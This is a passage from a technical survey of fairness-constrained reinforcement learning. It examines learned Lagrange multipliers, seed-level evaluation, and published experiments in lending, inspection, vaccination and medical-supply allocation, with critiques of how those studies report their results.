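Before deployment, the designer should freeze the policy and run it on fresh simulated data, with its randomness left on. If the multiplier is part of the state, its update has to keep running. The designer should then compare the results with those of a policy trained with λ = 0, to see whether the constraint binds and how much it reduces efficiency, and with those of simple rules, to see whether learning helped. For example, sending the clinic to B on two days in five, whatever the weather, satisfies the 40% minimum and yields 0.84. A trained policy that also satisfies the minimum but yields 0.85 has learned almost nothing about the weather, since 0.92 is possible.

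Each training seed deserves its own row in the results. The following numbers are invented. Ten seeds of the same program, trained to give B at least 40% of visits, produce policies with these shares:

| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's share (%) | 48 | 46 | 45 | 44 | 43 | 42 | 37 | 35 | 33 | 30 |
| Meets the minimum? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |

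Four of the ten policies break the rule, the worst by 10 percentage points, and the authority will deploy only one policy. Reporting only the mean, 40.3%, would make this look like a success. If each policy ran for 10,000 simulated days, the standard error is only about half a percentage point, so bad luck in the evaluation can't explain these results. With 100 days it would be about 5 points, and seed 7 could easily be a fair policy on an unlucky run.

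Ten seeds are also too few to estimate precisely how often training fails. Four failures out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Even no failures out of ten would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

The designer can train against a stricter limit than the real one, which Spoor and colleagues mention but don't test. If a training minimum of 45% raised every seed's result by 5 points, seeds 9 and 10 would still fail. A minimum of 50% would bring all ten to at least 40%, and the average benefit would fall from about 0.92 to 0.89, assuming each policy is otherwise as good as it can be. The seeds won't all move by the same amount, so the designer has to try several training limits and repeat the test.

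The easier response is to deploy one of the six policies that passed. This is fine for a single deployment if a second batch of fresh runs confirms the result, since the best of ten scores is partly luck. But it doesn't make the training reliable, so the agency will face the same problem whenever it retrains.

A policy can also meet a group's limit while neglecting most of the group, as has happened in credit simulations. If B has ten villages and the clinic only visits two of them, B's share may be a perfect 40%, but the Gini coefficient among its villages is 0.8. It helps to report this coefficient for each group, along with the share of people who were never served and the average outcome of the worst-off tenth. Jabbari and Wang concede the same weakness in their own measure, which compares only group averages.

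The designer should evaluate the policy over runs longer than the training episodes, perhaps three or ten times as long, and plot unfairness over time. Training on 50-step episodes doesn't account for anything that happens later, so a lending policy may stop investing in borrowers near the end, or leave a wealth gap that is within the limit at step 50 but still growing. The designer should also check the spread between runs, because the coin-tossing clinic would pass any test that averages over them.

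Finally, the designer should find out which of the simulator's errors matter. The clinic's best policy for a 40% minimum goes to B on 80% of dry days. If only a third of days are dry, the same policy gives B a 27% share. A lender could run the same kind of test by varying how quickly refused applicants stop applying, or how much a loan raises later income. A policy that fails under a plausible change needs either more varied training or a multiplier that keeps adjusting in use, as in Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' method. In the clinic example, the shortfall in visits would raise λ until the clinic also went to B on some wet days.

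## Lending experiments

Lending experiments can test whether a fairness constraint still works once the population has reacted to it. Palit and colleagues ran such a test in July 2026, using learned multipliers with several learning algorithms, including SAC.

### A population that reacts to its lender

Their simulator, Eutopia, contains 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting wealth based on a census dataset. Men start out $13,200 richer on average. Each person's loan request is a fixed amount, averaging about $30,000 across the population. The lender charges 18% interest, and a borrower who repays gains 17% of the loan. A borrower who defaults loses nothing, so a loan can never leave a borrower worse off, unlike in Jabbari and Wang's model.

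The risk of default ranges from 25% for the poorest member of each group to 5% for the richest. Each person's risk stays the same, even if they become twenty times wealthier. Men and women are equally risky as groups. The lender breaks even at a risk of 0.18/1.18, or 15.3%, so a lender that knew everyone's risk would approve the safer half of each group. Approving everyone barely makes a profit.

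Each approval briefly raises the rate at which the borrower's group applies, and a group also applies more when it is richer than average. If men are 10% richer than average and women 10% poorer, men's basic application rate is 1.5 times women's. More applications bring more loans, which increase the group's wealth and lead to still more applications. A rule that approves everyone ends with a gap of 3,263 units, and men's wealth grows about ten times as much as women's.

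Palit and colleagues compare two definitions of fairness. *Equality of outcome* concerns each group's average wealth, and *equality of opportunity* concerns the approval rate among creditworthy applicants. They test each with three constraints: a limit on the gap between the groups, a minimum for the worse-off group, and a minimum for the two groups' total. They limit the gap to 12% of average wealth or 10 percentage points in approval rate.

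After every episode of 200 decision steps, the multiplier changes by

λ ← λ + 0.1 × violation / limit,

and stays between 0.0001 and 10. A gap of twice the limit raises λ by 0.1, and a gap of zero lowers it by 0.1.

Each learner trains for 1,000 episodes and then keeps learning through 3,000 episodes of deployment, during which wealth carries over from one episode to the next. Every setting uses ten seeds. The two main learners are plain policy gradient, which treats the population as fixed, and *performative policy gradient*, which accounts for how the population will respond to the policy. It does this with a simplified copy of the simulator, which a real lender wouldn't have.

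### Equal approval rates, unequal wealth

With learned multipliers, performative policy gradient ended deployment as follows:

| Constraint | Profit (millions) | Wealth gap | Loans per man / woman | Men / women never served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth, gap limit | 1.30 | 72, men ahead | 243 / 227 | 0% / 0% |
| Wealth, minimum | 1.27 | 3,082, women ahead | 80 / 790 | 0% / 0% |
| Wealth, total | 4.72 | 1,956, women ahead | 71 / 512 | 6% / 0% |
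| Approval, gap limit | 7.44 | 1,087, men ahead | 318 / 80 | 24% / 21% |
| Approval, minimum | 6.71 | 208, men ahead | 231 / 191 | 26% / 15% |
| Approval, total | 6.76 | 535, men ahead | 265 / 152 | 25% / 17% |

The same learner with no fairness constraint earned 7.50 million and left a gap of 1,181.

The limit on the approval gap therefore changed very little. The policy met it early, and λ fell to its floor within 40 episodes. By the end, the lender had approved about 65% of applications from each group. But men had filed 5.8 million applications and women 1.5 million, so equal approval rates gave men about four times as many loans. As Xu and colleagues warned, approval rates don't count people who stop applying. The share of women who received a loan in a given episode peaked early and then fell to 1.8%, while the share of men rose to 12%.

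Palit and colleagues call this the *delayed impact of fairness*. The phrase comes from a 2018 paper by Liu and colleagues, which showed that a rule can be fair at each decision and still harm the group it is meant to protect. In that model, as in Jabbari and Wang's, extra approvals can do direct harm. The effect in Eutopia was milder. The reported gaps and growth ratios imply that women gained roughly 360 units each under the approval-gap limit and 320 with no constraint. The limit didn't hurt them, but it hardly helped them after the first few dozen episodes.

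Constraints on approval also left between 15% and 26% of each group without a loan in 3,000 episodes. These constraints count only people whom the simulator labels creditworthy, so a lender can meet them without ever lending to the riskiest applicants. Constraints on wealth reward any loan that is likely to be repaid, including loans to risky applicants, and they left almost nobody without a loan.

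The minimum for the poorer group's wealth had the worst result, which counts against the earlier argument for minimum guarantees over gap limits. At the start of deployment, the large multiplier λ favoured women, who soon overtook men. Men then applied less and less. The lender was already approving nearly everyone, so it could help men only by refusing women, and a minimum for men doesn't reward refusing women. λ stayed at its cap for most of deployment without any effect. A minimum guarantee works poorly when one group's success reduces the other's applications, because the lender can't fix that by approving more people.

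### A learned multiplier against a fixed weight

The gap limit on wealth kept the two groups close together, but its profit of 1.30 million is only 17% of what the unconstrained lender earned. Palit and colleagues therefore trained the same learner again with λ fixed at 1.87:

| | Learned λ | λ fixed at 1.87 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit (millions) | 1.30 | 4.91 |
| Wealth gap | 72 | 46.5 |
| Men's growth / women's growth | 1.06 | 1.05 |
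| Share of applications approved, men / women | 75% / 74% | 59% / 58% |
| Never served, men / women | 0% / 0% | 1% / 1% |
| Gini coefficient of loans, men / women | 0.08 / 0.09 | 0.38 / 0.36 |

The fixed weight earned nearly four times as much and left a smaller gap, though it spread loans less evenly within each group. The paper recommends this fixed-weight policy. Its main results table lists the policy's figures for this setting alongside results from learned multipliers, and only an appendix explains the difference. The headline finding that this constraint keeps two-thirds of the maximum profit therefore comes from a fixed penalty. The main text also credits the setting's success to a multiplier that keeps adjusting throughout deployment, which can't explain the results because the policy's weight never changed.

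The learned multiplier did keep moving, but it was oscillating. It climbed from 0.5 to its cap of 10 by episode 545 and then swung between the cap and the floor, spending about half of all episodes at the cap. A constraint on wealth is especially prone to this. When the clinic changes its policy, B's share of visits changes at once. A lender's policy only sets how fast the wealth gap grows or shrinks. If x is men's lead, b is how fast it would grow without a penalty, c is the effect of λ on that growth and d is the limit, then roughly

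rate of change of x = b − cλ

rate of change of λ = η(x − d).

Together these give x″ = −cη(x − d), which describes an undamped oscillation like the one in the clinic with a slow actor. Here the oscillation continues even if the policy responds to λ immediately. A proportional term would damp it, but the study didn't include one.

The cap was also too high. On an average loan the lender earns 5.4 units if the borrower repays and loses 30 if not. The fairness term adds about λ for each repaid loan to the poorer group and subtracts about λ for each one to the richer group. A lender that looked only one step ahead would approve a person with default risk q if

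(1 − q)(5.4 ± λ) > 30q,

with a plus sign for the poorer group. That gives these cutoffs:

| λ | Poorer group: approve if risk is below | Richer group: approve if risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| 1.87 | 19.5% | 10.5% |
| 10 | Everyone approved | No one approved |

Such a lender already approves everyone in the poorer group and no one in the richer group at λ = 4.6, so raising λ from 4.6 to 10 doesn't change its decisions. But λ falls by at most 0.1 per episode, so after reaching 10 it needs at least 54 episodes to return to 4.6. This is the windup problem from the earlier section on stability. Windup also explains the low profit, since a lender at the cap ignores risk almost completely.

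The weight of 1.87 does better partly because it leaves room to select by risk. The sign of the fairness term also depends on which group is richer, so the bonus moves to the other group as soon as that group becomes richer. This gives the policy immediate feedback on the gap without any dual update, but nothing in the training sets a limit on how large a gap is acceptable. Palit and colleagues chose 1.87 because the learned multipliers for the two gap limits crossed at that value during pre-training, and they report no other weights. One fixed weight therefore beat one badly behaved dual update, but a slower update with a lower cap might have done as well.

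Both gaps in the table are also smaller than the gap in a typical run. They are differences between averages over ten seeds, so a run in which men finish 300 ahead cancels one in which women finish 300 ahead. For the learned multiplier, the average size of the gap within a run was 252, compared with 72 in the table. Judging by the number of loans and the average gain on each, average wealth ended near 1,080, so the 12% limit allowed a gap of about 130. The average gap within a run was nearly twice that limit. For the fixed weight, the reported spread across seeds suggests a typical gap of about 75.

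The learned version was also fragile. When Palit and colleagues doubled the strength of the population's response, it controlled the gap with some seeds but not others, and the average gap within a run rose from 252 to 1,201. Doubling the initial wealth gap raised the average gap to 673 and cut profit by 55%. They did not repeat these tests with the fixed weight.

### What SAC learned

An appendix reports results for SAC in the same six settings. SAC learned nearly the same rule every time, approving applicants above a fixed score. It approved 53% of men's applications in all six settings and about 55% of women's in five. Between 11% and 12% of the approved loans defaulted, compared with 15% for the population. In five settings the multiplier was at its minimum for between 75% and 99% of deployment. Four of those settings ended almost identically, with profits of 6.9 to 7.0 million, wealth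 gaps of about 1,510 and men's wealth growing more than nine times as much as women's.

Palit and colleagues conclude that SAC ignores its fairness objective, and they leave it out of the main comparison. The results under the gap limit on wealth don't fit that conclusion:

| Learner, with the gap limit on wealth | Profit (millions) | Wealth gap | Men's growth / women's growth |
|---|---|---|---|
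| Plain policy gradient, learned λ | 0.37 | 745 | 0.19 |
| Performative policy gradient, learned λ | 1.30 | 72 | 1.06 |
| Performative policy gradient, λ = 1.87 | 4.91 | 46.5 | 1.05 |
| SAC, learned λ | 5.26 | 8 | 0.97 |

SAC had the highest profit and the smallest gap, outperforming the policy the paper recommends on both. If the constraint had not affected SAC, the gap in this setting should have been about 1,510, as in the other four.

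A multiplier near zero is weak evidence that a learner is ignoring fairness. The multiplier λ can stay at its floor only if the policy meets its constraint most of the time, and a Lagrangian method is then supposed to maximise profit. SAC came close to maximising profit in the four similar settings, since a lender that knew everyone's risk would approve the safest 51% of each group and end with a gap of 1,517. Performative policy gradient also had its multiplier at the floor for more than 93% of deployment under all three approval constraints. The paper treats that as a weakness of the constraints, and the same explanation would apply to SAC.

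It is less clear how SAC kept the gap so small. Palit and colleagues say that it applied the same cutoff to both groups, but it also did so in the settings with large gaps. More likely, λ was above its floor long enough at some point to help women catch up, after which a common cutoff could keep the groups level. In Eutopia a small lead compounds, so a short correction can change the outcome thousands of episodes later. The multiplier's average over deployment would not show such a correction.

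SAC's gap of 8 is again a difference between averages over seeds, and the table gives no spread, so individual runs may have had much larger gaps in both directions. The paper also doesn't report how many people SAC never served. SAC may have excluded far more people than the 1% whom the fixed-weight policy left out, because its loans followed wealth closely and it refused roughly the lower-scoring half of applicants at every step. A lender that cares only about the two groups' averages would have reason to choose SAC, but one that wants to reach nearly everyone would first need to know how many people it never served.

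SAC's profit fell from about 7.0 to 5.3 million under the wealth constraint, but much of the drop may come from the way Eutopia generates applications. A group's basic application rate rises in proportion to its relative wealth, but it can't fall below a quarter of what it would be if the groups were equally wealthy. If one group has nine times the wealth of the other, the two together apply about 40% more than two equally wealthy groups would. The lender therefore gets more applications from an unequal population, and there is no obvious reason to expect the same of real borrowers.

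SAC's results also affect the paper's main claim, that a learner should anticipate the population's response. Performative policy gradient earned six to seven times as much as plain policy gradient under the approval constraints, but plain policy gradient had mostly learned to approve everyone. Under the approval-gap limit, performative policy gradient earned 7.44 million, compared with 7.04 million for SAC, which doesn't anticipate the response either.

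### When the lender doesn't know how people will respond

Performative policy gradient needs a model of the population. *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (Yin, Raab and colleagues, 2023) studies lenders that must learn the population's response while they operate. The state is the current make-up of the population, and the action is a pair of score thresholds, one per group.

In their simulations, people copy whatever has worked for others in their group. Suppose half of a group is qualified, and being qualified brings an average benefit of 1.2, compared with 1.0 for being unqualified. The average benefit is 1.1, so the qualified share grows to 0.5 × 1.2/1.1, or about 55%. But qualifying takes effort, so when the lender accepts nearly everyone, the advantage of being qualified disappears and the qualified share falls. Too many approvals therefore make a group less creditworthy, whereas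 in Eutopia more approvals always make a group richer, so a policy that works in one simulator could fail in the other.

Their first algorithm, L-UCBFair, learns a true multiplier, λ. It estimates the future reward and fairness of each choice of thresholds and adds a bonus for choices it has rarely tried. It then favours choices with a high value of reward plus λ times fairness, and a dual update adjusts λ after each episode. The cap on λ is the episode length H divided by the margin by which some policy can satisfy the constraint, much like the bound on the optimal multiplier in the section on duality.

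Yin and colleagues prove that over K episodes of H steps each, the total loss of reward and the total violation both grow no faster than about H²√(d³K) with high probability, where d is the number of features that describe a state and action. The average violation per episode therefore shrinks towards zero. The result is strong because it covers continuous states and actions and needs no simulator. However, with 64 features, as in their experiments, and episodes of 100 steps, the bound on the average violation drops below the largest possible violation only after about H²d³, or 2.6 billion, episodes, ignoring constants, while the experiments ran for 2,000 iterations. The theorem also adds up violations across episodes before checking whether the total is positive, so a very fair episode can make up for an unfair one.

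The proof also assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in the features. The researchers trained a neural network on 100,000 random samples to produce suitable features. The network learned to predict reward and fairness, but they had to assume that the transitions were linear.

Their second algorithm, R-TD3, gives up guarantees and uses TD3, the deterministic relative of SAC described earlier. At step t of an episode it minimises

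(1 − t/H) × prediction loss + (t/H) × unfairness.

In a 150-step episode, unfairness is weighted a ninth as much as prediction loss at step 15, equally at step 75 and nine times as much at step 135. Yin and colleagues describe this as a Lagrangian with a time-dependent multiplier, but the formula has no fairness limit, and λ follows a preset schedule rather than responding to violations. The schedule is meant to let the policy tolerate some unfairness early if that makes the population easier to treat fairly later.

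The comparison policies optimised each step separately, with equal weights on prediction loss and unfairness. In the fully synthetic population, these policies drove both groups towards low qualification, while both reinforcement learners accepted fewer people at first and moved both groups towards high qualification. The learners could also aim for equal qualification rates between groups, which no step-by-step rule can do, because a decision doesn't affect qualifications in the same step.

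Those results used a reward that counted only correctly approved people. It had no penalty for approving someone who would default, so the best short-sighted policy was to approve nearly everyone, which lowers qualification in this model. When the researchers also rewarded correct refusals, R-TD3 generally still did better in the synthetic population but showed no clear benefit in the one based on census data. They report this as a negative result and warn that it is a risk for real deployments.

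### When only approved borrowers reveal whether they repay

The lenders in Eutopia can't see an applicant's default risk when they decide. But Palit and colleagues calculate the training reward from each applicant's true risk, and approval rates among the creditworthy from labels that include refused applicants. A real lender has neither kind of data, because it sees repayment only on approved loans, a problem known as *selective labels*.

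Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that lenders cannot measure equal opportunity by comparing approval rates among applicants known to be qualified, because they observe repayment only for people they approve. Suppose a lender approves 90 of 100 qualified applicants from one group and 10 of 100 from another. The true gap in approval rates is 0.8, but everyone in the repayment records was approved, so the measured rate is 100% in both groups. The measured gap would be zero under any lending policy. A dual update that relies on this measurement would lower λ to zero and leave it there, and the log would look like that of a fair policy.

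Their remedy starts with a second model that predicts whether refused applicants would have repaid. The lender uses real outcomes for the people it approved and predictions for everyone else. Errors in the predictions then distort the measurement. If r is the share of a group that the lender refuses, e is the average overestimate of repayment among those people, and m is the share of the group that the lender counts as qualified, then

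measured approval rate = true approval rate × (1 − re/m),

where both rates are among qualified people. Take a group in which half the members are truly qualified and the lender refuses half of all applicants. If the model overestimates their repayment by 0.1, then m is 0.55 and a true approval rate of 60% looks like 54.5%. A lender could therefore appear to close a gap just by making larger prediction errors for one group than for the other.

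The resulting method, SELLF, adds three things to PPO. It penalises the measured gap once it exceeds half the real limit, leaving the other half to cover prediction errors. When training the prediction model, it gives more weight to approved people who resemble those it refuses. It also penalises policies that split applicants too sharply, so that the lender keeps approving some people of every kind. Without that last penalty, some training records for the disadvantaged group reached weights above 150, so a few borrowers could dominate the estimate. The penalty weights are fixed by hand, with 12 combinations tried, so SELLF is not a Lagrangian method with a learned multiplier.

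The lending test used ten credit-score bands based on real American data. A borrower moves up one band after repaying and down one after defaulting. The lender gains 0.2 on a repaid loan and loses 0.8 on a default. Each method trained for 500,000 steps with a limit of 0.05 on the gap in approval rates among qualified applicants. The comparison included FOCOPS, a constrained method with a learned multiplier, and two earlier fairness methods, POCAR and ELBERT, which the next section covers.

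| Method | True gap | Lender's gain |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no fairness term | 0.38 | 625 |
| POCAR | 0.37 | 627 |
| ELBERT | 0.30 | 630 |
| FOCOPS | 0.41 | 627 |
| POCAR with access to hidden labels | 0.05 | 157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 246 |

The gains here exclude the 1,000 units that each lender starts with. Valdrighi and colleagues include them in their totals, which makes the loss from fairness look smaller than it was. SELLF's total is 23% lower than PPO's by their figures, but its gain is 61% lower.

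The failure of FOCOPS doesn't show that learned multipliers are unsuited to selective labels. According to the main text, the rival methods measured fairness only among approved applicants, so FOCOPS had no violation to correct. But an appendix suggests that FOCOPS used the predicted labels, which would leave its failure unexplained. In a school-admission simulation with the same kind of constraint, FOCOPS reached a gap of 0.05 and earned more than SELLF. The study didn't combine SELLF's correction for prediction errors with a learned multiplier, although the two seem compatible, since the dual update only needs a better estimate of the violation.

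The evidence is also thin because Valdrighi and colleagues trained each method only once per setting. They then ran each trained policy ten times, so the small error bars in their tables don't include variation between training seeds. In lending, SELLF had an advantage only under the equal opportunity constraint. When decisions had to be equally accurate for both groups, SELLF's gap of 0.07 exceeded the limit, while PPO, with no fairness term, stayed within it at 0.04. Under the equal qualification constraint, every method ended with a gap of 0.42.

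SELLF's exploration harms some borrowers as well as the lender. It approves some applicants mainly to collect data on whether similar people repay. In this simulation, people in the lowest score bands default more often than not, and each default lowers their score. The loans that make the fairness measurement more accurate therefore lower the scores of many applicants who already score worst. A lender could limit this harm by keeping exploratory loans small, or by concentrating them on people whose repayment is uncertain rather than unlikely.

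## Experiments in inspection, epidemics, medical supply, ride-hailing and teams

Outside lending, researchers have trained policies to inspect sites, vaccinate people, deliver supplies, dispatch taxis and divide work within a team. Some use a hand-set fairness penalty instead of a learned multiplier λ. Others learn λ, but so do several of the methods they are compared with, so it is hard to attribute a better score to λ.

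### Two shared simulators

Three of the studies use the same two simulators. The inspection simulator comes from a 2020 paper by D'Amour and colleagues, and the vaccination simulator from a 2019 paper by Atwood and colleagues.

In the inspection simulator, an agency divides a few units of attention among several sites at each step. Each unit lets the agency find up to one incident and, by deterrence, lowers the site's incident rate by 0.1. If a site gets no attention, its rate rises by 0.1. Unfairness is the largest difference between any two sites in the share of their incidents that the agency has found so far.

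In the vaccination simulator, a disease spreads through a social network and a health agency can vaccinate one person per step. Each infected neighbour passes the disease to a susceptible person with probability 0.5. An algorithm splits the network into two communities, and unfairness is the difference between them in vaccinations per new infection. This measure can make a community look favoured because its vaccinations worked. If each community gets 5 doses and one then has 2 new infections while the other has 10, their ratios are 2.5 and 0.5, even if the doses are what kept the first community's infections low.

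### POCAR: penalising actions that widen the gap

Yu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*, trained PPO on both simulators and on a lending one. Their method, POCAR, changes PPO's advantage estimate, A. If Δ is the current unfairness and Δ′ the unfairness one step later, the new advantage is

β₀A + β₁ min(0, ω − Δ) + β₂ min(0, Δ − Δ′),

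where the last term applies only while Δ is above the tolerance ω. The β₁ term penalises being in an unfair state, and the β₂ term penalises an action after which unfairness rises. The weights are fixed, so the penalty doesn't grow if the policy keeps exceeding the tolerance.

The β₁ term probably does very little because it depends on the state but not on the action, so it lowers the advantage of every action in that state equally. In an ordinary policy gradient, this shift cancels out on average, and PPO's clipping makes the cancellation only slightly less exact. That leaves the β₂ term, which covers one step ahead and weakens as an episode goes on. If inspectors have found 60 of a site's 100 incidents, missing one more lowers its rate by about 0.006. After 1,000 incidents at the same rate, a miss lowers it by only 0.0006.

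The experiments compared POCAR with plain PPO, PPO with the fairness penalty in its reward, some human-designed rules, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which restricts each policy update so that the estimated cost stays within its limit.

With six units of attention and five sites, all the PPO versions earned more reward than a greedy rule that sends each unit wherever an incident is most likely. POCAR did about as well as the PPO version with the penalty in its reward. With ten sites, the agency could no longer cover every site at once, and the greedy rule's incident rates grew out of control. In that setting, POCAR earned clearly more reward than the reward-penalty version and was fairer. CPO matched POCAR's fairness and earned more early in the episode, but took two to three times as long to train. In the vaccination experiment, POCAR and the reward-penalty version were equally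 fair and earned about the same reward.

CPO did badly in the five-site test because it pushed the incident rates to zero early on. The reward adds a point for each incident found and subtracts a quarter of a point for each one missed, so an agency that prevents every incident earns nothing. From the starting rates that Xu and colleagues list for this simulator, six units are enough to bring all five sites to zero in under 50 steps. A real inspectorate would prefer that result, but the PPO policies earned more because they kept some incidents going.

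In vaccination and lending, CPO was among the fairest methods but earned little reward. A limit that is too strict would produce this pattern. Yu and colleagues compare the methods at one setting each, so their results don't show whether CPO would have matched POCAR with a looser limit.

### ELBERT: a squared penalty with a fixed weight

Xu and colleagues' method, ELBERT, penalises the squared gap between groups' long-term benefit rates. They compared it with POCAR, plain PPO and PPO with a reward penalty, but not with CPO or any Lagrangian method.

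On the original inspection and vaccination simulators, the fairness methods ended with almost the same small gap. In inspection, even plain PPO had a gap of only about 0.05, so POCAR's five-site test left fairness methods little to improve. Xu and colleagues therefore made both simulators harder.

In the harder vaccination test, people who have recovered can become susceptible again. ELBERT reduced the gap to 0.01 and matched plain PPO's reward. The reward-penalty version reached the same gap but with much less reward. POCAR's gap was larger because, according to Xu and colleagues, it considers only the next step. In lending, ELBERT's gap was 0.02, compared with about 0.16 for plain PPO, although the simulator gave every method data on whether refused applicants would have repaid.

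The harder inspection test has 30 units of attention to divide among five sites, which together start with 107.5 incidents per step. ELBERT had both the smallest gap and the highest reward. A fairness penalty can't raise the best achievable reward, so plain PPO must have stopped short of its own optimum. Equalizing discovery rates also loses almost no reward at first, because while incidents far outnumber units, each unit finds about one incident at any site. Equal rates require about 8.4 units at the busiest site and 3.5 at the quietest. This allocation loses more reward later, because a unit at the quietest site lowers future incidents ten times as much as a unit at the busiest.

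Extra attention to the neglected sites only partly explains why the gap closed. Xu and colleagues report that much of the change came from incidents becoming more common at the best-served site and rarer at the worst-served one. More incidents at a well-served site lower its discovery rate, which counts as progress towards equality.

A learned multiplier might have helped set ELBERT's weight α. Xu and colleagues used values from 10 to 200,000 in different tests, and found that too high a value could make the gap grow again. A squared penalty also acts like the proportional term of a PID controller without the integral term. Its slope is 2α times the gap, so the pressure to close the gap fades as the gap shrinks. In the clinic with two districts, where each unit of B's share lowers the daily benefit by 0.4, a squared penalty on B's shortfall from 40% leaves a shortfall of 0.2/α, or 20 percentage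 points at α = 1 and 2 points at α = 10. A dual update would keep raising the multiplier until the shortfall was gone.

### F-PPO: swapping actions after the policy chooses

*Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Lear and Zhang, 2024) distinguishes fair treatment now from fair conditions later. In inspection, fair treatment means giving each site the same number of units over a recent window, and fair conditions mean similar incident rates across sites. In vaccination, fair treatment means similar vaccination ratios in the two communities, and fair conditions mean similar health.

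Their method, F-PPO, handles conditions through the advantage. It penalises a step if treatment is currently unfair and the difference in conditions grows, and rewards a step if treatment is fair and the difference shrinks. The weight on this term, λ, is fixed at 1 for lending and 0.25 for vaccination. It isn't a Lagrange multiplier, because no dual update changes it.

For fair treatment, F-PPO changes the policy's decisions directly. In inspection, it moves a unit from one site to another if the move makes the allocation more even and the policy gave the two sites probabilities within 0.08 of each other. In vaccination, it can give the dose to someone in the other community whom the policy rated almost as highly. The permitted difference in ratings starts at zero, becomes 0.01 at training round 50, and grows by 20% per round until it reaches 0.35 about 20 rounds later.

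F-PPO achieved the most equal conditions in both simulators. POCAR's immediate treatment was fairer, but its reward was among the lowest in inspection and the lowest in vaccination. When Hu and colleagues removed the swaps, F-PPO no longer kept treatment fair during training, so its fair treatment had come from editing actions. They also list a "CPO agent" among their human-designed rules for inspection and describe it as trying to find the most incidents. That sounds more like the greedy rule than a constrained learner, so the study may have no constrained baseline.

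The two vaccination studies also define a simple rule called Max differently. Yu and colleagues' version vaccinates the people with the most neighbours, and it earned less than every PPO version in their tests. Hu and colleagues' version vaccinates the person with the most *infected* neighbours. It was highly unfair, but it earned more than any learned policy in their tests, which shows that beating a weak rule is poor evidence that a learned policy is efficient.

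### Rules that depend on the situation

A health authority might want a conditional rule, such as equal shares for all districts unless every high-need district already has enough. *Situational-Constrained Sequential Resources Allocation via Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents SCRL, a method for such rules, and tests it on a map of simulated demand for medical supplies in a district of Beijing during COVID-19 and a map of farmland in Saskatchewan that needs pesticide.

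A vehicle or drone crosses the map and releases supplies at a constant rate, so each of five regions receives an amount proportional to the time spent there. The reward at each step is −0.1/(1 + speed), which measures only how sparingly the vehicle uses its supplies. It does not include patients treated or crops saved, so only the constraints can account for need.

One medical rule states that if the two low-demand regions receive more than 800 units, the three high-demand regions must receive at least 1,200. This is the same as requiring

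low-demand total ≤ 800 *or* high-demand total ≥ 1,200.

The zero-gap theorem from the section on duality does not apply to this rule because the rule contains an "or". For example, one policy might give 800 units to the low-demand regions and none to the others, while another gives 1,600 to the low-demand regions and 1,200 to the others. Both policies satisfy the rule, but their average gives 1,200 and 600, which violates it.

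#### How SCRL chooses between alternatives

SCRL gives each alternative its own penalty κ and adjusts it by a dual update. Zhang and colleagues show that for a single linear constraint, κ is a Lagrange multiplier, apart from a scaling factor. For an "or" rule, SCRL picks one alternative at random at each step, with probability inversely proportional to its κ, and applies only that alternative's penalty. Once any alternative's κ reaches zero, the whole rule carries no penalty.

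On average, the two alternatives contribute equally to the penalty under SCRL's random choice, although Zhang and colleagues explain that choice as a way to favour the alternative closer to being satisfied. If the penalties are 1 and 3, SCRL picks the smaller one 75% of the time and the larger one 25% of the time, so each contributes 0.75. The smaller penalty's higher frequency always exactly offsets its size. This is useful when one alternative is impossible to satisfy. If its κ rises to 1,000 while the other's stays at 1, each still contributes only about 1, so the large multiplier can't overwhelm the reward.

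#### Results on the two maps

Zhang and colleagues compared SCRL with DDPG, which ignores the constraints, and with three methods that learn multipliers: RCPO, CAL and DCRL. DCRL can enforce only one alternative of an "or" rule, so they trained a version for each. The table gives average violations over ten runs, with the better DCRL version in each row:

| Task | DDPG | RCPO | CAL | DCRL | SCRL |
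|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, if–then rule | 4.8 | 5.1 | 16.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Medical, equal shares unless all have enough | 30.2 | 33.4 | 13.3 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Medical, equal shares and enough for all | 54.0 | 54.0 | 36.2 | 41.0 | 37.2 |
| Farm, if–then rule | 4.9 | 11.5 | 6.7 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Farm, equal shares unless all have enough | 10.4 | 1.3 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Farm, equal shares and enough for all | 19.5 | 13.2 | 18.6 | 20.3 | 4.3 |

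SCRL satisfied all four conditional rules almost perfectly but used far more supplies to do so. On the farm's if–then rule, its reward was −45.4, compared with −2.1 for DDPG. Neither SCRL nor the better DCRL version violated the medical if–then rule, and their rewards were similar, at −13.1 and −14.7.

The multiplier can't explain SCRL's advantage, since the three constrained methods it was compared with also have multipliers, but those methods were trained on a different constraint. Zhang and colleagues gave RCPO and CAL a substitute cost for each state and action because, they said, these methods can't handle limits on regional totals. But they also showed in a proof how to write any single limit of this kind as an ordinary cost, which RCPO could have used without approximation. The comparison therefore makes older Lagrangian methods look weaker than they are.

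The random choice contributed little. A version that always applied the smaller penalty had average violations of 0.7 and 0.3 on the two maps, both well within the spread between runs.

A designer could also train one policy for each alternative and keep the one with the highest reward among those that satisfy the rule. In a farm test with four alternatives, two of the four DCRL versions satisfied the rule, with rewards of −16.7 and −48.3, while SCRL satisfied it with a reward of −11.8. Training a policy for each alternative is practical for one rule, but ten rules with two alternatives each would produce 1,024 combinations. SCRL would then have an advantage because it needs only one training run.

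The rows that demand both equal shares and enough for all contain no "or", so there SCRL is an ordinary Lagrangian method with several multipliers. It failed on the medical map, where CAL did slightly better. Zhang and colleagues note that such combinations may be impossible to satisfy, but the amounts in the medical rule are compatible, since giving regions 1 to 4 amounts of 100, 300, 200 and 200 would meet every minimum and split the total evenly. Either the vehicle's movements can't produce such a split, or training failed to find it. The equal-shares requirement also leaves no margin, which makes multipliers prone to grow.

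### Ride-hailing: whose interests does λ protect?

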